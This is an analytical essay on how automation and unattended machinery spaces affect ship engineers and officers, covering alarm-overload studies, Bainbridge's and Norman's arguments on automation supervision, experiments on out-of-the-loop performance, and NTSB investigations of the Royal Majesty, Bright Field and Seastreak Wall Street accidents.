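Commander E. R. Chapman of the Royal Navy called machinery control rooms splendid places, but in *Do We Use All Our Senses?* (1970) he worried about what an engineer could not perceive inside one. He described a sleepy watchkeeper at two in the morning who remembers that one of the shaft's bearings has been running a little hot. On his way to look at it, he lifts a hatch and hears a swishing sound mixed with the familiar rumble of the shaft. Water from a broken cooling pipe has already reached the shaft.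 The watchkeeper deals with it easily and reports it in the morning.

Chapman wrote that an engineer in the control room has more knobs than a theatre organ but plays it "without listening to the music". The room can replace his senses only where designers have fitted adequate instruments. Because every instrument costs money to buy and maintain, designers provided only what was essential for operation and safety. They did not fit a television camera, flood warnings, a vibration meter on every machine or a device for detecting smells. Instead, they relied on a junior engineer to use his own senses on his rounds. Chapman thought this would work only if an experienced watchkeeper had first taught him to use his eyes, ears, nose and hands.

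Chapman's story is a better argument for rounds than for a permanent watch. The man on watch had nearly forgotten the hot bearing, and he found the water by luck when he went to look at something else. A cheap float switch in the shaft passage would have detected it sooner. SOLAS now requires a means of detecting liquid in the bilges of unattended machinery spaces, so rulemakers have filled at least one of the gaps Chapman listed.

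A trained engineer on his rounds is more likely to catch slow changes and faults that no sensor covers, but an alarm catches sudden changes sooner, as long as the designer has chosen the right place to measure. Suppose the bearing normally runs at 50°C and its alarm sounds at 70°C. If a partial blockage starts to raise the temperature by 3 degrees an hour at 23:00, the alarm will sound at 05:40. An engineer who puts his hand on the housing at 03:00 will find it 12 degrees hotter than usual, 2 hours and 40 minutes before the alarm. If the oil supply fails suddenly instead and the temperature climbs by 5 degrees a minute, the alarm will sound after four minutes, when the engineer may be at the other end of the plant.

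Engineers lose practice as well as information. Heemskerk recalled "heated discussions" when the Royal Navy adopted control rooms in the late 1950s, between people who wanted men beside the machinery and people who valued the better overview from a control room. By 1986 the concern was what would happen if the control room was left unattended too. Heemskerk expected engineers to become less skilled at running the plant by hand, and asked how quickly those skills would fade and whether drills could preserve them. He also thought that fairly reliable equipment might be worse for the crew than very unreliable equipment, because people who seldom see a failure may not know how to handle one. He had no measurements and offered these as questions for the navy to study. Experimenters were beginning to test the same concerns on people who monitored other kinds of automation.

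Engineers also benefited. The National Academies described ships where engineers no longer stood watches of four hours on and eight off. They worked together from eight in the morning until five, often on the same problem, with one of them on call at night. They had more company, were more satisfied with their jobs and got more done. A rested team that has spent the day repairing a pump may understand it better than a tired man who looks at its gauge every four hours. But the committee found that officers on the bridge, who had shared their watches with engineers below, felt increasingly alienated once the engineers switched to day work.

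### Smaller crews and ship losses

The National Academies found from Lloyd's casualty reports that the share of the world's commercial ships lost each year fell from about 0.65% to 0.32% between 1970 and 1988. This suggests that unattended engine rooms did not make ships much more dangerous. Over roughly the same period, average crews on American ships shrank from the low thirties to the low twenties, and many foreign ships sailed with fewer than 20 people. Injuries per seaman on American deep-sea ships also fell by more than 40%.

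The committee could not say what part smaller crews had played in this. None of the accident databases recorded crew size in a form that a computer could search, and more than a quarter of the original Coast Guard accident reports that members checked omitted it. Members then looked up 51 ships belonging to eight foreign companies that reportedly used small crews, and found 13 accidents in 448 ship-years. This was about a tenth of the rate they had found for another group of ships with small crews, which suggested that some of the 51 had been out of service or that accidents outside American waters often went unreported. The committee also had no matching ships with large crews for comparison.

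As crews shrank, equipment improved, rules became stricter and inspections became more thorough. Tankers, for example, began to fill their tanks with inert gas to prevent explosions. The recorded loss rate of 0.32% therefore does not show the effect of smaller crews unless we know how far losses would have fallen without them. If the other improvements alone would have brought the rate down to 0.25%, smaller crews led to the loss of 7 more ships a year for every 10,000 at sea. If those improvements would have brought it down only to 0.40%, smaller crews prevented the loss of 8.

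Crew size is also a poor stand-in for remote monitoring, because a ship could cut cooks, deckhands and painters and still keep an engineer beside the engine all night. Missed machinery faults rarely lead to the total loss of a ship. An engine that stops in mid-ocean usually delays the ship and costs the owner money. Engineers could therefore have become noticeably worse at catching faults without any visible rise in the number of ships lost. The figures do rule out a harm so large that it outweighed every other improvement of the period.

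Comparisons within a single company are more useful, because the owner and the kind of work stay roughly the same. One operator cut the crews of 16 ships from 34 people to 21. The yearly injury rate per crew member was almost unchanged in the three years after the cut, so each ship would have had nearly 40% fewer injuries. At another company, ship accidents fluctuated around 0.53 per ship per year while crews shrank. Neither result suggests that smaller crews caused obvious harm, but the injury rate is weak evidence of whether engineers noticed machinery faults in time.

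Union representatives told the committee that safety had deteriorated because of fatigue, poor maintenance and fewer chances to train on the job, while operators generally said it had improved. Each group had an interest in its answer. One case supports the unions' concern about maintenance. In 1988 a ship lost electrical power and propulsion together near the harbour entrance at Portland, Maine, and the regional Coast Guard commander wrote that the ship's reduced engineering crew had made adequate maintenance "impossible". More sensors would not have given the engineers more time for maintenance.

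### When an alarm keeps the watch

Alarm records are more relevant to remote monitoring than ship losses are. Lloyd's Register is a classification society, which sets and checks technical standards for ships. Its *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) draws on more than 40 million alarm-related events from 11 ships, recorded over a combined total of just over 2,000 days of operation.

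Fewer than half of the 11 ships met a benchmark of fewer than 30 alarms an hour, according to Professional Mariner's *New report details practical steps to reduce alarm overload*. The benchmark comes from other industries and is generous for ships because it assumes a control room that is always staffed. At 30 alarms an hour, an engineer on call from 22:00 to 06:00 would get 240 in a night.

The best-known finding is that alarms disturbed 63% of rest periods on ships with unattended machinery spaces. Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch (2025), in *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, explain where the number comes from. It covers five of the 11 ships and counts the periods between 22:00 and 06:00 in which the system recorded at least one alarm. The five ships differed so much that the average describes none of them well:

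| Ship | Nights with no alarm | Most alarms in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger and vehicle ferry | 9% | 73 |
| Chemical tanker | 6% | 79 |
| Vehicle cargo ship | 17% | 282 |
| Offshore supply ship | 70% | 52 |
| Product tanker | 62% | 21 |

On the chemical tanker, only about one night in 17 passed without an alarm. On the product tanker, more than half did, so running a tanker this way doesn't have to cause frequent alarms. A simple average of the five ships gives 67% disturbed nights rather than the published 63%, perhaps because the published figure gives more weight to ships with longer records. The figure also doesn't measure lost sleep, because an alarm in the log may have woken one engineer, several, or nobody if someone was already working in the control room. Five ships cannot represent the world fleet, although the researchers deliberately chose ships with good safety records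 and suspected that others would do worse.

Schliemann-Haug and colleagues also compared the records with the test a ship must pass before it may run unattended. At sea trials, the ship has to run for four to six hours while observers note every alarm and every time the crew steps in. Based on their own reading of the rules, they suggested that 95% of such intervals in service should pass without an alarm. These ships fell far short of that target, with at least one alarm in 38% to 84% of the intervals.

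Engineers who keep responding to alarms that need no action will learn to expect that none is needed. When the researchers asked watchkeepers about the ten alarms they saw most often, those in engine control rooms said that only 32% required them to do anything. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) reports that engineers on one large cruise ship estimated they got 22 alarms an hour, while the log showed 105. The engineers may have guessed badly, or they may have stopped noticing most of the alarms. During one cruise ship's departure, the person on watch silenced 34 of the 42 alarms the researchers saw because they were repetitive, irrelevant or illogical.

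On some systems, an alarm that the watchkeeper silences but does not formally acknowledge will not sound when the reading crosses its limit again. Some crews also bypass the alarm circuits. The British draft safety guidance *Work on machinery and power systems* (2019) would forbid anyone to isolate an alarm system without permission from the master and the chief engineer. This leaves the decision to people who know the plant, but the fault that set off the alarm may remain.

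Reliable alarms matter more when the engine room is unattended. An engineer beside the machinery can silence an alarm and still hear that a pump sounds wrong, while an engineer in bed has only the alarm to rely on. If no alarm sounds, the plant may be running well, but a sensor may also have failed, someone may have muted the alarm, or there may be a fault that no sensor measures. Designers can guard against some of these problems, for example by making a broken wire trigger an alarm, but the rest have to be caught on the next inspection round.

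An engineer on call also learns of a problem later than a watchkeeper would. A watchkeeper may have seen a pressure falling for an hour before it became serious. The engineer on call is alerted only when the pressure crosses a limit, and then has to work out why, perhaps minutes after waking. In a serious failure, there may be hundreds of alarms to deal with. When the cruise ship *Viking Sky* lost electrical power, about 1,000 alarms went off in the first 10 seconds, and investigators said this made it hard to find the cause. In the survey, 38% of the engine-room watchkeepers said that in a major fault they always had to accept alarms without having time to read them.

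Crews can do a good deal to reduce the number of alarms. One of the researchers spent a week with the engineers of a cruise ship, working on the ship's ten most frequent alarms. They dealt with six, which had produced about 21% of all the ship's alarms over the previous six months, and the owner later dealt with the other four, which had produced another 27%. Two of the ten alarms came from hot wells, tanks in the ship's steam plant, and had sounded more than 27,000 times in those six months. Someone had fitted two valves the wrong way round, so the automatic controllers were adjusting the temperature in the wrong direction. The alarms seemed to be a nuisance but were accurate, and removing them would have hidden the fault.

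The rules on alarms still mostly deal with one alarm at a time. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues found that the shipping industry's code on alerts sets no measurable limit on the total number of alerts. Delegates at an IMO meeting in January 2026 considered a new performance standard for alerts in engine control rooms. Lloyd's Register's *From research to regulation* (2026) reports that IMO members are setting up a group, coordinated by the Danish Maritime Authority, to continue the work. The Institute of Marine Engineering, Science and Technology asked the same meeting to treat engine-room alarms separately from bridge alerts, according to Riviera.

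## From 1983: experiments on people who monitor automation

An engineer woken by an alarm has to take over a plant he has not been running. From the early 1980s, psychologists studied the same problem in chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. They mostly agreed that automation can leave its supervisors badly prepared for a failure, but disagreed about why. The cause matters to a shipowner because one explanation calls for more practice at the controls and the other for better displays.

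### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as he can and leave them whatever he can't think how to automate. The remaining work is usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

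Taking over requires skill at the controls. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and overcorrects, like a helmsman working a plain steam valve. These skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored for years may be no better than a beginner. If the plant responds oddly, he can't easily tell whether it is faulty or he misjudged his last move. Because he takes over only when something has gone wrong, he needs more skill than he did when he ran the plant every day.

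The supervisor also needs to know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge thought that a person in control keeps in mind the results of predictions and decisions he has already made, rather than a list of readings. This knowledge takes time to build up, and operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to act at once doesn't have that time.

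Monitoring is no easier, because experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person can't keep useful visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms are therefore needed, and someone has to notice when they fail. Making the operator keep a log doesn't ensure attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. The operator also can't check a computer's decisions in real time if it was installed because it makes them faster and better than he does, so he can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

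Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Her final irony was that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice.

Her paper bases its argument on other people's studies, and some of those studies gave evidence against it. In one, people controlled a single process better by hand, but in a complex cockpit simulator they did better with an autopilot. In another, pilots dealing with an aircraft emergency reported planning further ahead when the autopilot was flying, presumably because it gave them time to think. So automation can sometimes help people understand a situation, particularly when they would otherwise be very busy.

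*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later reassessment of the argument, looked at case studies from three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

### Norman's case for feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, accepted most of these difficulties but blamed them on automatic systems giving their supervisors too little feedback about what the systems were doing. He presented the paper to the Royal Society, which published it in 1990.

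One of his examples was a China Airlines Boeing 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power in 1985. The loss should have made the aircraft turn to the right, but the autopilot corrected for it, so the crew felt nothing unusual. When the autopilot could correct no further, the aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it.

Norman then asked the reader to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The captain would still not have been flying, but a first officer who had to keep adding correction would probably have mentioned it, and somebody would have looked at the engines. Norman concluded that taking the captain off the controls caused the problem only when the captain was also cut off from information about what the controls were doing.

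To show that this could happen without any automation, Norman described a commuter aircraft that crashed on Cape Cod in 1979. The captain became incapacitated during the approach, perhaps by a heart attack. The first officer made nearly all the required calls and got no answer, but this captain rarely answered anyway. United Airlines had earlier run a simulator study in which captains pretended to be incapacitated on approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew member took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise the problem and correct it. This evidence supports Norman's point about feedback but weakens his thought experiment, because a human colleague keeps the captain informed only if he speaks.

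Norman thought designers left feedback out because the machine works without it. An autopilot that keeps the aircraft level meets its designer's requirements, even if it doesn't show how much correction it is applying. Nobody notices the omission until the autopilot can no longer correct enough.

### What each explanation predicts

A ship's autopilot can hide a fault in the same way. Minorsky's rule includes a term that keeps adding rudder until the ship is back on course. Suppose a ship with two propellers slowly loses power on one side. The autopilot might hold 2 degrees of rudder at midnight and 8 degrees by one o'clock, while the heading stays the same. An officer steering by hand would have noticed that he needed more and more rudder.

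On Norman's view, a well-designed message about the growing rudder angle should give the supervising officer much the same awareness, and he could leave the steering to the autopilot. Bainbridge's argument implies that the officer would still be worse off. He would know about the rudder, but he would be out of practice at steering and would not have been thinking through the ship's responses. If the autopilot had worked properly for months, he might also have stopped reading its messages.

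The two overlap a good deal. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure, and wanted automatic systems to watch for unusual changes. She was less hopeful about displays. She pointed out that if a computer can calculate what the readings should be, it might as well do the monitoring itself, and the operator still has to know whether the computer is right. She also wondered whether people would learn less about a plant if its display was so clear that they never had to think.

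Norman's own evidence shows that displaying the information isn't enough. In another of his cases, an airliner was losing fuel from one wing, and the autopilot held the aircraft level by turning the pilots' control wheel. All three crew members could see the wheel, but no one noticed that it had turned until the second officer reported an odd fuel reading. Norman later took part in an informal rerun in a NASA simulator. The second officer there also missed the turned wheel, even though he had read the report of the original incident.

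Norman used "feedback" to mean something closer to a colleague's conversation than to another dial. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to design it, and that existing attempts either gave people too little information or annoyed them with repeated prompts. In a later essay about automated cars, he warned that automation is most dangerous when it does nearly everything, because supervisors become complacent. This view is closer to Bainbridge's, since complacency comes from long experience of a system that works.

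To find out who was right, an experimenter would have to keep the division of work the same and change only the feedback. Most of the experiments that followed instead changed how much of the task the person performed.

### Failing the expert system

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports the best-known of these experiments. Participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that draws conclusions from stored specialist knowledge. The experimenters varied how much control participants kept, then made the expert system fail so that participants had to decide for themselves.

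After the failure, low situational awareness was associated with slower decisions. People who had kept some control lost less awareness, and a middle level of automation seemed to protect both awareness and recovery best. Endsley and Kiris considered three possible reasons for the loss of awareness: people had become less vigilant, they were passively receiving answers instead of working them out, or they were getting different feedback. They thought passive processing was the most likely reason.

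This result favours Bainbridge, but it doesn't refute Norman, who could fairly say that an expert system of that period gave nothing like a first officer's running commentary. The experiment also doesn't prove that poor awareness caused the slow decisions. Automation may have caused both separately, for example if participants decided slowly because they needed a few moments to remember how to do the task.

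Mica Endsley later tested a finer scale of automation with David Kaber. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) divided a control task into monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They gave each part to the person, the computer or both, defining ten levels from manual control to full automation. At one of the lower levels, the person made all the decisions and the computer carried them out, roughly as an autopilot does when a ship's officer chooses each change of course.

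Thirty students then played a simple game. Coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds, and the players had to eliminate them before they arrived. There were too many to eliminate them all, so the players needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two trials, the automation handed over control three times, for a minute each. In the other two, the experimenters froze the game three times to measure awareness with SAGAT.

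Students dealt with the most boxes when they planned and the computer helped carry out the plan. They did worse when the computer also suggested strategies, perhaps because they had to consider those as well as their own. The most boxes reached the centre under manual control.

Endsley and Kaber's 1999 paper, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, seems to describe the same experiment more fully and adds the results for failures. Having the computer carry out the actions helped during normal work, but made people worse at recovering when it failed. Awareness tended to be higher at the more automated levels, the opposite of what Endsley had found with Kiris. This may be because players who no longer had to eliminate each box by hand had more time to look at the rest of the screen.

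In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets for pilots. When the pilots kept only the final decision to release a weapon, they responded faster on a monitoring task than when the computer did everything. They may have stayed more alert because they knew they would have to act.

### Eighteen experiments together

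Individual experiments like these were small, and their results often disagreed. In 2014 Linda Onnasch led a meta-analysis of 18 such experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. In the combined results, more automation improved performance while it worked and made performance worse when it failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

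Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by result, treating results as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two. An experiment scored +1 if every increase in automation improved the result, −1 if every increase made it worse, and 0 if automation made no consistent difference.

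| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit during routine work is well supported, but the two harms are less certain. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the expected direction, and got p-values of 0.03 for performance after a failure and 0.049 for awareness. Two-tailed tests would have roughly doubled these, putting both above the usual limit of 0.05. The researchers had good reason to expect harm, so their choice is defensible, but the result for awareness is fragile. Only five of the 11 experiments found that automation reduced awareness, while four found no effect and two, both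 by Endsley and Kaber, found an improvement.

The measure of awareness also combined direct questions with counts of certain mistakes that were taken as signs of lost awareness, such as following the automation's wrong advice. So Billings's worry about circular explanations applies here too. Ranks also don't measure how much harm automation did. A failure that slowed people by two seconds counts the same as one that stopped them from completing the task, provided both differences were statistically significant.

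The researchers found the sharpest trade-off when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. For experiments that crossed this line, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. On a ship, this would be the difference between a system that warns the officer about a crossing vessel and one that also decides how to avoid it. The harm could plausibly start here, because someone who still has to choose an action must keep thinking about the situation. But only two of the six experiments in this comparison measured performance after a failure, so the figure is weak evidence for such a sharp boundary.

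They also checked whether better displays reduced the harm, as Norman would expect, and found no sign of it. They were reluctant to conclude that displays don't help, because the experiments were too few to detect a moderate benefit.

### Trained operators in a nuclear control room

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, one used Air Force personnel who were new to the task, and three used experts. The meta-analysis found no difference between experts and novices, but three experiments with experts are too few to settle the question. In one of those three, which tested air traffic controllers, automation had no measurable effect on routine work, recovery or awareness.

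Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the lumberjack effect on expert operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a nuclear plant's whole control room. Crews ran test procedures on a system that relieves excess pressure. They worked either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. During the tests, a valve failed to close, and the crew had to deal with it.

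More automation did not make the crews significantly worse at handling the fault, and their measured awareness went up. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems.

Jamieson and Skraaning had also argued in an earlier exchange that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so researchers can't use a simple experiment to predict how people will perform in a control room. They thought researchers should study complex workplaces directly and draw design principles from the findings. A student playing a ten-minute game doesn't have years of experience to draw on or crewmates to ask, and has little reason to care if it goes wrong. But experts may have more to lose from automation, because they have skills that can fade.

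Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. The most important is that the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself breaks down or gives bad advice, whereas in this experiment the valve failed. The computerised procedures kept working and may have helped the crew to find the fault.

The objection is a fair defence of the theory, but it limits how far the theory applies to ships. An autopilot can fail, but so can the steering gear while the autopilot is working. If the steering gear fails, the officer is in the same position as the nuclear crew, whose results suggest that he may not be worse off for having had the autopilot's help. The China Airlines flight combined the two cases, because the engine failed first and the autopilot hid the failure until it reached its own limit. How much automation harms recovery may therefore depend on whether it reveals or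 hides equipment faults, which is close to what Norman argued.

Another objection is that the researchers measured awareness by asking operators how important different plant readings were at a given moment. As Wickens and colleagues pointed out, an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Any trained officer on the ship coming up the river in the first section would say that the rudder angle was important, but his awareness depends on whether he has seen that it reads zero.

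The operators' ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop with more automation. Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight, while Jamieson and Skraaning discounted them because performance had not suffered. Jamieson and Skraaning have a point here, since people are poor judges of their own awareness.

The study may also have had too few crews to reveal a real difference, with eight in each order of conditions. It measured recovery but not routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between the two.

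Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) answered each objection in *The Harder They Fall?* and kept their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues had admitted that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators and that whether the effect applies in real workplaces was an open question. For now, the lumberjack effect is a reasonable expectation for a novice whose automation suddenly stops working, but only a hypothesis for an experienced crew dealing with a fault in the plant.

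Newer work has not settled the matter. In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification of automation failures, which should at least help researchers agree on what counts as one. There are more experienced drivers to study than nuclear control room operators, but the findings on driving are mixed too. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, undertook a meta-analysis because earlier studies disagreed about whether drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on and whether it changed their mental workload.

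### Not acting, not sensing and having too much to watch

Someone who supervises ships from an office may lose awareness for three separate reasons. He isn't steering, he can't feel the ship or see it directly, and he may have several ships to watch. In a 2000 presentation, Endsley likewise listed being out of the loop separately from changes in workload and in the displays.

Most of these experiments varied only whether a person or the computer controlled the task. People sat at the same screen either way, so the experiments can show what happens when a person stops acting, but not what an officer loses by leaving the ship.

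*Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations* had people control a simulated robotic arm in space. Of the 11 experiments in the meta-analysis, it showed the strongest link between more automation and lower awareness. But the experiment didn't vary how remote participants were from the arm, so distance can't explain the difference in awareness between conditions.

Most of the evidence about operators who can't sense a process directly comes from observation. Norman cited Shoshana Zuboff's description of a paper mill where operators had once walked the floor, smelling, hearing and feeling the process. They now sat above it in a soundproof glass control room, with meters that didn't give them the same information. Norman thought this physical isolation would be acceptable if people still knew the critical state of the machinery. This example alone can't show whether better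 meters would have been enough, because the operators had also handed over much of the work to automatic controls.

Having too much to watch is a separate problem. Kaber and Endsley observed that a monitor often has less to do than a manual operator but far more to check. The meta-analysis found no clear difference between experiments with one task and those with two or three. This result is weak evidence about someone watching a fleet, because the experiments differed in many other ways and the extra tasks were often unrelated to the automated one.

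The number of ships might matter because an operator with more ships has less time to watch each one. If he divides his attention equally among six ships, he can give each one 10 seconds a minute. A ship making eight knots travels about 200 metres during the 50 seconds when he is looking at the others. A good alarm would make him look sooner, but he would then have to remember which ship it was and what it had been doing.

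Each cause also has its own remedy. Regular spells of hand steering may keep a supervisor in practice, but they won't let him feel the hull slam into a wave. Better cameras and motion sensors might restore some of that, but they wouldn't help a supervisor with six ships to watch, who needs fewer ships or more colleagues.

If a study finds that an operator watching six ships from ashore has poorer awareness than an officer steering one ship from its bridge, the cause could be the automation, the distance or the number of ships. To find out which, researchers would have to change one thing at a time. They could first have the officer switch on the autopilot on the bridge, then steer the same ship by hand from ashore, and only then take on more ships.

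## 1995 to 2017: accidents in which the bridge misread the state of its own controls

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated four accidents between 1995 and 2017 in which everyone controlling the ship was aboard it, so distance from the ship can't explain what went wrong. In each, somebody held a false belief about the ship's own equipment. Three were cases of mode confusion, which means acting on a wrong belief about which setting a system is in or which station controls it. In the fourth, the engine of the *Bright Field* stopped and restarted without the right people knowing.

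### The *Royal Majesty*, 1995

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. Its autopilot followed a programmed track, using positions from a satellite navigation (GPS) receiver. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the cable to the receiver's antenna began to separate at its connector. The cable ran in the open across the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it, and someone had painted over it at least twice.

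Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning. It took the last known position and kept adding the distance the ship should have covered on its heading at its measured speed. This method doesn't account for wind or current pushing a ship sideways. A steady wind from the east-north-east pushed the ship off course, and by the following night it was 17 miles west of its track. The drift averaged about half a knot over some 34 hours, which nobody could feel in the open ocean.

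The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) explains why the autopilot's alarm for bad positions stayed silent. The autopilot compared the receiver's position with its own dead-reckoning estimate and would sound a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 metres. But the receiver was now using dead reckoning too, with the same compass and speed log. Both estimates left out the drift, so they agreed almost perfectly however far the ship went off course.

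The receiver marked its positions as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed the autopilot to read the mark. They had assumed that a GPS receiver without satellites would send blank positions or none.

The receiver also signaled the crew by chirping for one second and then displaying the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a screen about three inches high, in the chart room behind the main console. It had a connection for a louder external alarm, but the installer had not used it. The watch officers knew what the letters meant and read the ship's position off this screen every hour to plot it on a paper chart, yet all of them testified that they had not seen the letters. The master had ordered the plotting as a check on the receiver, but it could not reveal an error because the plotted positions came from that same receiver.

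The officers had some reason to rely on the alarm. On earlier voyages, a poor satellite signal had made the radar map jump about and had usually set the alarm off, so they had learned to expect visible or audible signs of a bad position. The NTSB called their reliance on the alarm a "primary/backup inversion", a term from the researchers Wiener and Curry for relying on a warning and no longer checking the instrument it is meant to back up. The autopilot's manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly. Bainbridge had made much the same point about process plants.

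Loran-C, a radio navigation system independent of GPS, showed the right position when the ship grounded, and the NTSB found no sign that it had failed earlier. The chief officer testified that he had compared the Loran-C and GPS positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. If the drift was steady, the ship was already about 14 miles off course by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately comparing the two systems.

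At 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target about where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck 17 miles to the west, but the glare of the setting sun kept him from checking. His relief, the second officer, never saw the next buoy. At about 20:30 a lookout reported a yellow light, and soon afterwards both lookouts reported several high red lights. The second officer acknowledged the reports but didn't act on them. The master asked him about the buoy at about 21:45 and again at about 22:00. Both times the second officer said he had seen it, because the GPS showed the ship on track. A few minutes after the master left the bridge, a lookout reported blue and white water ahead, and again the second officer took no action. The ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket at 22:25. Nobody was injured, but the damage and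 lost revenue cost about $7 million.

In principle the crew had 34 hours to find the mistake. The autopilot could have compared the receiver's position with Loran-C's and sounded an alarm if they differed by more than 2 miles, a limit that allows for Loran's error of up to a mile near Bermuda. At half a knot of drift, that alarm would have sounded within about six hours. A depth alarm might still have given the second officer up to 40 minutes' warning, but it was set to zero, the setting the crew used in harbour to keep it quiet.

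### The *Bright Field*, 1996

On 14 December 1996 the bulk carrier *Bright Field* was carrying about 56,000 tonnes of corn down the Mississippi through New Orleans. A river pilot, a local specialist who directs ships through difficult water, was giving the steering and engine orders. The pilot had asked the master whether the engine was in good order, and the master had said yes. Nobody told the pilot that the engine had twice failed to start from the bridge that morning and that the engineers had started it from below.

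At about 14:06, as the ship passed under the city's bridges, the engine's oil pressure fell. A standby oil pump should have started automatically but didn't, and the safety system shut the engine down. The NTSB's *Allision of the Liberian Freighter Bright Field with the Poydras Street Wharf* (1998) explains how people could mistake the shutdown for just a loss of speed. Water flowing past the propeller kept it and the engine turning, so the gauge on the bridge fell from about 70 revolutions a minute to 30 instead of to zero.

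The pilot noticed the engine slowing before he looked at any gauge, because the ship went quiet and stopped vibrating. He asked the master and the second mate whether there was a problem and heard no answer, though the master thought he had answered. The second mate telephoned the engine control room, asked in Chinese why the engine was slowing, and told the chief engineer to increase speed at once because they were passing the bridges. The mate spoke in a normal tone, and the chief engineer assumed he wanted to get past the bridges sooner. The engineer could see the oil pressure and engine speed but not the river, and he did not know that the ship was swinging towards a crowded waterfront.

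The chief engineer had restored power by about 14:08. A button in the control room would also have made the engine pick up speed slightly faster, but the engineers used it only on orders from the bridge, and the bridge gave no such order.

The pilot spoke no Chinese, the crew gave him no report in English, and he went on believing that the engine was dead when it was running again. He had promptly recognized the failure from the feel of the ship, and he expected to feel the vibration return. He said he never did, though the master said the vibration was obvious when the engine later went astern. Meanwhile, the pilot was sounding the whistle to warn people ashore, and the noise kept the man standing by the anchors from hearing the master on the radio.

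The crew in the control room answered an order for full astern at 14:10, and shortly afterwards the ship hit a wharf beside a shopping mall and a hotel. It missed one moored passenger vessel by less than 170 feet and stopped about 70 feet from another. Sixty-two people were injured while getting away.

The bridge therefore had a little over four minutes to act, and the engine was available for about half of that time. The NTSB could not determine whether the pilot or crew could have prevented the accident, given the current and the ship's speed. It found that the probable cause was the owner's poor oversight of maintenance. The case is good evidence that a bridge and an engine room can each have only part of the information about what is happening, but weaker evidence that sharing that information would have prevented the accident.

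### The *Seastreak Wall Street*, 2013

The *Seastreak Wall Street* was a fast commuter ferry between New Jersey and Manhattan. In 2012 its owner replaced its waterjets with propellers whose blades could swivel to push the ferry ahead or astern. In the normal mode, called Combinator, one lever for each engine controlled both the engine's speed and the blade angle. In Backup mode, the lever controlled only the engine's speed, and the captain set the blade angle with push-buttons.

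On the morning of 9 January 2013 the captain felt a slight vibration near the Verrazano-Narrows Bridge and suspected that something had caught in a propeller. He switched to Backup mode so that he could adjust the blades separately. He later said that he had switched back, but the NTSB's *Allision of the Passenger Vessel Seastreak Wall Street with Pier 11* (2014) concluded that he had not. This is what happened when he then tried to slow down for the pier:

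| Levers moved astern | Combinator mode | Backup mode |
|---|---|---|
| Engine speed | Rises | Rises |
| Propeller blades | Swivel to push astern | Stay as they were, pushing ahead |
| The ferry | Slows | Speeds up |

The captain had begun to slow about 700 yards out, roughly 90 seconds before the impact. The ferry's speed fell to 9 knots and then, within eight seconds, rose to about 14. He had just moved from the centre control station to the one on the starboard side, where he could see the pier better, and he wrongly guessed that the transfer of control had failed. He went back to the centre station, pulled the levers astern there, and returned to the starboard side to try again. The ferry struck the pier at about 12 knots, and 80 of the 331 people aboard were injured, four of them seriously.

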